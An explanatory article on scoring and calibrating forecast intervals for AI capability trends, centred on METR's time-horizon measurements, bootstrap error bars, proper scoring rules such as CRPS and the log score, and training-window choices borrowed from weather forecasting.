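# Calibrating forecast intervals for AI capabilities from limited data

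## What a forecast interval claims and how it is scored

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, usually by extending the trend in some measured score. Anyone preparing for such systems needs to know both the best guess and how far off it may be, so forecasters often attach a forecast interval, which is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, readers who rely on them will prepare for too few possibilities. Most of the statistical methods for setting and correcting these intervals come from weather forecasters, who have records of many thousands of forecasts, while AI forecasters have only a few dozen models to learn from.

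Much recent forecasting concerns the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes for leading models. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve for the model's chance of success against the time a human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than a person.

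### A forecast with a range

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. So she gave a 60% chance that the result would be between 15 and about 40 hours, a 20% chance that it would be shorter and a 20% chance that it would be longer.

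A year-end figure of 60 hours would fall outside that range without refuting it, since Cotra had allowed a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. A figure of 30 hours would not prove the range right either, because a much wider range would also have contained it. The stated 60% means that about six in ten of all the ranges Cotra issues with this probability should contain the outcome. Cotra published three more 60% ranges on the same day, for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($60 billion to $300 billion), for the share of Americans who name technology as the most important issue (1% to 7%) and for AI's net favourability in polls (minus 10 to plus 8 points). Four outcomes are still too few to test the claim, because even if 60% were the right probability for every range and the outcomes were independent, two or fewer of the four ranges would contain their outcomes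 about half the time.

A forecast also needs a quantity that someone will measure. Cotra described the 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, though probably around 40 hours "in reality". In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so most of Cotra's range was above what the suite could measure reliably. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put recent models at about a human working week. That is so close to 40 hours that whether the outcome falls inside Cotra's range depends on the exact figure and the choice of task suite.

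### Distribution, coverage, calibration, sharpness

Any such range summarizes a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of values of the future quantity. Traders on the betting site Manifold produced a distribution for almost the same question. In an undated snapshot of *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, they gave a 95% chance to a horizon above 8 hours, 53% to one above 20, 45% to one above 21 and 5% to one above 50. The median is therefore a little over 20 hours. The central 90% interval, which leaves an equal probability of 5% at each end, runs from 8 to 50 hours. The central 60% interval runs from roughly 14 to 34 hours, fairly close to Cotra's.

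If forecasters give only medians, the only way to check them is to see whether outcomes land above them half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 3 from the public. These medians differ by at most half an hour, but that does not show how uncertain any of the groups was.

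Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given stated probability. Calibration is agreement between all the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so it depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, and narrower predictive distributions are sharper. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, an aim that most of the later literature adopts.

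Their simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a goal. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew $\mu$ and issued that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored $\mu$ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were well calibrated, since the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were only 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's, because the ideal forecaster used its knowledge of $\mu$.

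### Three ranges on one chart

Charts of AI progress show several kinds of range, often drawn with the same bars or shading, but only one kind is a forecast interval.

The vertical bar through a single model's point shows the uncertainty in that model's measured score. METR computes these bars by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the horizon on many random resamples of the data and recording how much it varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A January note on the metric's limits, published by METR (2026), says it is unknown whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. More tasks narrow the interval. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number lasting eight hours or more, the intervals for recent models narrowed significantly. However, resampling cannot reveal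 an error in the method itself. A March note from METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

A shaded band around the trend line shows uncertainty about where the line runs. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* describes the band on a common version of METR's chart as a 95% interval from resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Some analysts give the same kind of uncertainty as a range for the doubling time. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 bootstrap samples to estimate a spread of dates when AI agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. That spread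 shows how far the fitted date moves when the data change.

The uncertainty in a single score can differ greatly from the uncertainty in the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times that the scale is based on. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

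A forecast interval has to cover a future observation, and future observations do not sit on the line. In the simplest case, where the trend holds and the new observation's deviation is independent of the past ones, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast error}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{fitted line at that date}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{observations around the line}).$$

More data reduce the first term. The second stays, however well the forecaster knows the trend.

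A time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes that doubles every 4.3 months reaches about 33 hours after a year. With doubling times of 5.1 and 3.7 months, it reaches about 25 and 46 hours. Using 25 to 46 hours as a 95% forecast interval would leave out measurement error, which is often a factor of 2 in both directions according to the March note. If measurement error and uncertainty in the doubling time are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, combining them widens the interval to about 16 to 71 hours. This still omits real differences between models and any change in the trend.

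Measurement error on this scale is easy to underrate. By March 2026 METR had measured the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that measurement, with the upper end more than twelve times the lower. Fitting a lognormal distribution to the percentiles of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 75 hours, a ratio of about ten. The interval for a model that already existed was therefore proportionally wider than the forecast interval for the best model ten months later.

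### The PIT histogram

Coverage at 90% checks a distribution at only two points, while the probability integral transform (PIT) checks all of it. A forecast's PIT value is $F(y)$, where $F$ is its cumulative distribution function and $y$ is the outcome. This is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, or equivalently the percentile at which the outcome landed. If METR's longest reported horizon at the end of 2026 were 40 hours, the PIT value of Cotra's forecast would be 0.8.

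When the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth fall between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat. Intervals that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in the extremes, which makes the histogram U-shaped. Intervals that are too wide leave too many outcomes near the middle, which produces a hump. If the forecasts run consistently high or low, the histogram slopes. The histogram also shows coverage, since the coverage of a central 90% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95.

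Real histograms can mix these shapes. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) shows one for day-ahead temperature forecasts at an Alpine site, with a hump in the centre and peaks near 0.05 and 0.95. The normal curve was too wide for ordinary days and its tails were too thin for unusual ones, so widening or narrowing it would not have fixed both faults.

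A flat histogram is necessary for an ideal forecast but does not prove that a forecast is ideal. In the simulation above, the ideal and climatological forecasters both had flat histograms. A third forecaster's histogram was also flat, or very nearly, even though every one of its distributions was wrong. Each was, at random, centred half a unit too high, centred half a unit too low, or too wide, and the errors cancelled over 10,000 rounds. A ten-bin histogram also reveals little when there are only eight outcomes. For small samples, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommend plotting the cumulative share of PIT values against a straight diagonal line.

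### Two scores

Ranking forecasters, or choosing between two ways of setting a spread, requires a single number that rewards both calibration and sharpness. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) names the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as measures that do this. In the form used here, lower is better for both. Both are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe.

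The log score is minus the logarithm of the predictive density $f$ at the outcome. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$-\ln f(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term grows with the stated spread, so it penalises vague forecasts. The second term penalises the forecast's error, measured in units of that spread. Averaged over many forecasts with the same $\sigma$, the total is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error, so a forecaster gains nothing by stating a spread smaller or larger than the actual errors.

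The CRPS starts from yes-or-no questions like those on Manifold. For each threshold $t$, the forecaster has given a probability $F(t)$ that the outcome will be at or below $t$, and afterwards the answer is 1 or 0. The squared difference between probability and answer is the Brier score for that threshold. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

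For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form, which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, derived. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

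The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same unit as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast has no spread. The log score penalises a very distant miss far more heavily than the CRPS does.

On a scale of doublings (base-2 logarithms of hours), the percentiles of Cotra's forecast fit a normal distribution centred on 24 hours with a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. As an example, the table compares this forecast with an invented one that has the same median and half the spread.

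| Forecast (60% interval) | Outcome | Log score | CRPS, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 24 hours | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 19 to 31 hours | 24 hours | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 15 to 40 hours | 40 hours | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 19 to 31 hours | 40 hours | 1.59 | 0.51 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wider one if the outcome is at the median and worse if it is 40 hours. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which spread was better, and comparing them requires an average over many outcomes. In the simulation with 10,000 rounds, coverage and the PIT histogram did not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, but the average scores did. The ideal forecaster had a log score of 1.41 and a CRPS of 0.56, against 1.75 and 0.78 for the climatological forecaster.

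### From scoring to fitting

A score that ranks finished forecasts can also set the numbers inside a forecasting method. Suppose the method has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and the forecaster has $n$ past outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Maximum likelihood, the classical technique, chooses the $\theta$ under which those outcomes would have been most probable. If the errors are independent, the likelihood is a product of densities, and taking minus its logarithm gives

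$$-\ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(y_i;\theta) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln f_i(y_i;\theta) \;=\; n \times (\text{average log score}).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood also minimises the average log score on the training data. A forecaster who fits by maximum likelihood has therefore chosen a scoring rule, often without noticing. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters could use another proper score instead, and they fitted their weather forecasts by minimising the CRPS.

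Their method also uses correction parameters and a training window. A correction parameter is a number fitted to past forecasts and outcomes to adjust the centre or spread of later forecasts. The method started with an ensemble, a set of five computer forecasts of the same weather from different starting data, with variance $S^2$. The corrected forecast was a normal distribution whose mean was a constant $a$ plus a weighted sum of the five forecasts, and whose variance was $c + dS^2$. The correction parameters were $a$, $c$, $d$ and the five weights. The constant $c$ sets a minimum variance, however closely the five forecasts agree.

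The fit gave $c = 5.74$ and a $d$ of nearly zero for the air pressure forecast issued on 25 May 2000 for Hope Airport in British Columbia. The stated spread therefore came from the size of recent errors, with almost nothing added by the disagreement among the five forecasts. The raw ensemble ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, and this range nominally had a two-in-three chance of containing the outcome. The corrected interval with the same stated probability ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, about a third as wide.

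The study estimated those coefficients from the most recent 40 days with both forecasts and observations, a training window that moved forward with each new forecast. At the study's average rate of observation, 40 days held about 6,000 pressure readings. By comparison, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, covers 26 AI models.

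## Building the record and counting what it really contains

METR measured all 26 AI models in its data on the same set of tasks, and the newest measurements, which matter most to a forecast, are the least certain. A forecaster who fits a trend to the data without accounting for both facts will set intervals that are too narrow.

### Fixing the target

A quantity's trend can change severalfold depending on how the quantity is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to define a different horizon, the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Human testers fail more often on longer tasks, so this definition requires less reliability from a model as task length increases. A forecaster can reasonably choose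 either quantity, but an interval for one should not be used for the other.

The definition should also include the success rate and the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but just over one hour at 80%. METR reported in January that its method gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

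A forecaster must also choose whether to predict a model's true horizon or the figure METR will publish. Cotra forecast the published figure, which contains measurement error, so the interval has to allow for that error. An interval for the true horizon can leave it out, but then nobody can use a published figure to settle whether the forecast was right.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as depending jointly on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and agent software, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. A usable record has a column for each of these, plus the model's release date and the published range. It also keeps superseded values. For example, in March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty term from its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anyone who later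 tests a forecasting method on what forecasters knew in February needs the uncorrected numbers.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and calculates the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks, it has no usable human times and uses a time supplied by an expert.

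METR then runs the AI model on each task, typically six to eight times. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. The results go into a logistic curve for that model. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

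The same two numbers determine every other horizon. At 80% success,

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

The error bars come from a hierarchical bootstrap. A computer draws 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and attempts within each chosen task. It recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the published range. Drawing whole families matters because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, and treating those tasks as unrelated would make the range too narrow.

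This procedure produced METR's wide ranges for Claude Opus 4.5 (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours). Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

### Why the ranges grow as a benchmark saturates

METR's error bars used to be about a factor of 2 in each direction, but the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it has few longer ones for the best models. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

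A shallow curve makes the shortage worse. The 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. If a resample raises the model's fitted success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% without changing the slope, the 50% horizon moves from 12 hours to about 24. If the rate falls to 40% instead, the horizon drops to about 6 hours. When a resample happens to omit several of the long tasks the model failed, few failures remain to lower the curve, so it can cross 50% far beyond the longest task. This is how a suite with no tasks above 30 hours produces an upper limit of 66 hours.

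METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the newest estimates, of about a working week, come from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks provide data for fitting the top of the curve, but they are expensive to time, and METR's long tasks had already relied on guessed human times more often than its short ones.

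### What the error bars leave out

The bootstrap measures the uncertainty from task sampling, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. It treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as correct.

The human times are far from exact. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. When ErnestScribbler included this kind of uncertainty in the horizon estimates, there was little effect on doubling times. The horizon ranges widened by 14%, which is small for a range whose top is already twelve times its bottom.

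Noise in the human times can also inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. METR tried to measure this effect by adding more noise to the human times and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would instead raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

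METR's March analysis also varied the curve and the choice of tasks. The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| The same correction, with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min |
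| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Counting the model's failures on easy tasks as passes lowers its horizon by a quarter, even though it improves the model's record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there weigh heavily in the likelihood. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The horizon also falls on private tasks because Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four long, public machine-learning tasks, which had a large effect on its score. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

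All these alternatives fall within the published range of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just does. They all lower the estimate, as most of METR's other variations do, so a forecaster who centres the distribution on 12 hours is probably starting a little high.

There is no such agreement at 80% success. METR found that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. The 50% horizon is the safer target because these corrections to the 80% horizon are large and point in opposite directions.

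Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced that straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models. A fuller version used item-response theory, the statistics of exam scoring, to give each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, which depends on human time, the task's family and chance. They then hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the statistical models to the rest and scored the predictions for the hidden families. On all 12 measures, both versions scored better than a logistic curve with one shared slope, which in turn scored better than METR's standard method on 11.

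The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for an AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons that changed most were those between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% ranges. These are older points that a forecaster might have considered settled. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same line.

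### Keeping versions apart

When METR updated its suite from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026, it changed old scores as well as adding new ones. The score for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old version, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed different agent software. A forecaster therefore has to mix scores from both versions or use a series that starts later.

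Mixing scores from the two versions without adjustment can create a bend in the trend that has nothing to do with AI. Costa took seven models with scores on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms of the new scores against those of the old. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by a constant, the slope would be 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so the new version stretches the scale. The original METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months. With Costa's slope, the same progress would appear on the new version as a doubling every 5.8 months, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the confidence interval.

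Seven models are few to base such a conversion on. Costa calculates that seven shared models would reliably detect only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting 10% would take about 31. Costa also fits the slope as if the old scores were exact. A forecaster can fit the trend within one version and accept a shorter series, or convert the old scores and carry the uncertainty of the slope into the forecast. The same problem arises with the November suite, whose estimates need their own column until enough models have scores on both versions.

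### Deciding which models count

The natural series for forecasting the longest horizon at some date consists of record-holders, meaning models that beat every earlier score when they appeared. When several models are about equally capable, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record, so this series runs somewhat above the true frontier. This bias is misleading if the forecast is of true capability, though harmless if it is of a published record. METR itself sees little sense in asking whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best. Including every model within a fixed margin of the record makes the series less dependent on luck, provided the forecaster sets the margin before seeing how it affects the trend.

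Some record-holders may be missing. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. Before the November update, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Leaving out unreliable measurements can also bias the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, omits models whose measured 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. Among models with true horizons near 16 hours, this rule keeps those that happened to measure low and drops those that measured high, which flattens the recent end of the trend. Such a model could instead be entered as "above 16 hours". Maximum likelihood can handle that entry by using the probability of exceeding 16 hours in place of the density at an exact value, though the error model must allow for a true horizon somewhat below 16 hours.

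Some forecasters would rather plot capability against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, than against release date, but the public record barely allows it. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All the horizons belong to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate. Costa selected the sample for this purpose and does not present it as a census. Still, the gaps depend on company policy, so a forecaster cannot treat the seven as a random sample of the 62.

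### Choosing a scale

Time horizons suit a logarithmic scale because both their growth and their errors are multiplicative. On this scale, a factor-of-2 error is the same size for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a five-hour horizon. On a linear scale, the latest one or two models would determine almost the whole fit.

Percentages need a different treatment, since a straight line through them eventually passes 100%. The usual choice is the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, halving the errors by rising from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75, more than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%. Errors in the answer key distort this scale near the maximum score. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, so the calculation has to treat 98% as the maximum.

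The choice of scale affects conclusions. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two was 0.976 in logits, as if MMLU-Pro were harder by a constant amount, but 1.312 in percentages, as if it also spread the models further apart.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes supports this for time horizons. The objection is a serious problem for statements such as "progress doubled this year", but less so for forecast intervals. A 90% interval for the logarithm of a horizon converts exactly into a 90% interval in hours, because the conversion preserves percentiles. The forecaster needs only a scale on which past errors have roughly the same size and shape throughout, and can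 check those errors to see whether the logarithm is such a scale.

### How many observations the record holds

With 26 models, 228 tasks and six attempts at each, METR's method would produce more than 35,000 passes and fails, but much of this is repetition. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all fails. The actual figure was 83%. A sixth attempt usually repeats the result of the first five, so running the models more often would hardly narrow the ranges.

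Models repeat one another as well, because they all take the same test. If METR has the wrong human time for a task, the error affects every model that attempts it. When $n$ errors of equal size all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. For 26 models and a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4.3. Adding models cannot raise it above 5.

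Shared errors distort a trend less than an average, because an error common to every model doesn't change the doubling time. Errors shared only by neighbouring models can still distort the trend. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data had only 14 tasks. If those tasks happened to suit AI models, the horizons of all the leading models that year were overestimated, and the trend steepened for a reason unrelated to progress. A reply to the post pointed out that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other datasets. This evidence supports the long-run slope much better than the slope of the latest year.

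Errors in the human times could have the same effect. METR noted in January that most of its longer tasks lack measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates would distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another bias. If stronger testers took the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the doubling time would change. Readers cannot test for this with the public data.

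A trend fit should not treat METR's published ranges as independent, because METR bootstraps each model separately and the ranges don't show how errors are shared across models. A better procedure draws one set of tasks, re-estimates every model on that set, refits the trend and repeats, so that shared errors move the models' estimates together. This still captures only the variation within one task suite. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Sixteen sources contributed, but weighting them by their shares gives the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources. Without a second long-running programme that measures the same models, nobody can estimate how far METR's choices of tasks and methods bias the whole series.

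### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons far exceed what AI agents achieve in companies' own research. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the conversion may account for part of these ratios. Even the benchmark horizon at 80% success is disputed.

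OpenAI's own figures support the objection in a milder form. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) studied how coding agents perform in the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two bands crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours in October. Extending the March curve to shorter tasks puts its crossing at about 50 minutes. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they suggest that the workplace horizon was nearly 20 times shorter than a working week in October, even though it had doubled about every five months. Naam looked at 80% success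 between June and October and found much slower growth than the benchmark extrapolations imply. Whether the gap is stable or widening therefore depends on the success rate and the months chosen.

Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's human times are for people with little background in the task, such as a new hire or a contractor, and someone who knows the project would finish sooner. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher four hours may therefore be longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. Within OpenAI, estimated success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so even one company has no single workplace horizon.

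An interval for METR's horizon can still be correct for METR's tasks, but it can't be read as a forecast of what agents will do in a company. A forecaster who wants the workplace figure has to divide by the gap, which is also uncertain. Cotra's forecast had a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, so the top of the 60% interval was 2.7 times the bottom. If the gap has an independent standard deviation of one doubling, the combined standard deviation is 1.31 doublings, and the top of the interval becomes 4.6 times the bottom.

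## Choosing the trend and the training window

The start date of a fit can change the forecast more than almost any other choice the forecaster makes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon using three start dates. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

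### What a longer window gains and loses

Suppose $r$ models a year appear at even intervals over a window of $T$ years, and each one's log horizon deviates from the trend by an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. With more than a few models, the variance of the fitted growth rate is about

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{growth rate}) \approx \frac{12\,\sigma^2}{r\,T^3}.$$

The variance of the estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to the cube of the window length, because a longer window contains more models and also spreads them further apart. Halving the window therefore multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. In January 2026, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortened the window from three years to two and raised the standard error by more than 80%.

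A long training window biases the estimated growth rate if the true rate changed partway through, because the fitted line averages the old rate with the new one. Adding more data from before the change cannot remove this bias. The expected squared error of the estimate is its variance plus its squared bias, so lengthening the window helps only while the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. A forecaster can estimate the variance from the scatter of the points, but the bias depends on whether and when the trend changed, which is hard to establish from a dozen models.

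### What weather forecasters found

Gneiting and colleagues chose a 40-day training window for their air pressure forecasts after trying every length from 19 to 62 days and scoring each on the same 39 days in spring 2000. The average error fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about constant up to 45 days and then rose slowly, presumably because the biases of the weather models change with the season. The CRPS and the log score followed the same pattern. Windows under 30 days also gave intervals that were too narrow, while windows of 30 to 60 days gave coverage close to the stated two-thirds.

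Short windows produce narrow intervals because the model fits accidents of the training data. Its training errors are then smaller than its errors on new days, and the width of the intervals is calculated from the training errors. Even a 19-day window held about 3,000 pressure readings, but readings from the same day share the same weather, so they amount to far fewer independent observations. The team also chose the window using the same days it later used to report the method's accuracy. That matters little here because every window between 30 and 45 days did about equally well. It would matter more for an AI forecaster who tried several start dates against a handful of outcomes and kept the best.

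Wilks and Hamill (2007) got a different result from a much longer record in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*. They used a weather model frozen in its version of about 1998 and rerun for every day since 1979. They corrected its forecasts for 19 American weather stations, training on either 1, 2, 5, 15 or 25 years of data from days near the same calendar date, or just the preceding 45 days. Training on 15 or 25 years improved the forecasts by about as much as shortening the lead time by a day. Going from 15 to 25 years added little, and 45 recent days did about as well as one year.

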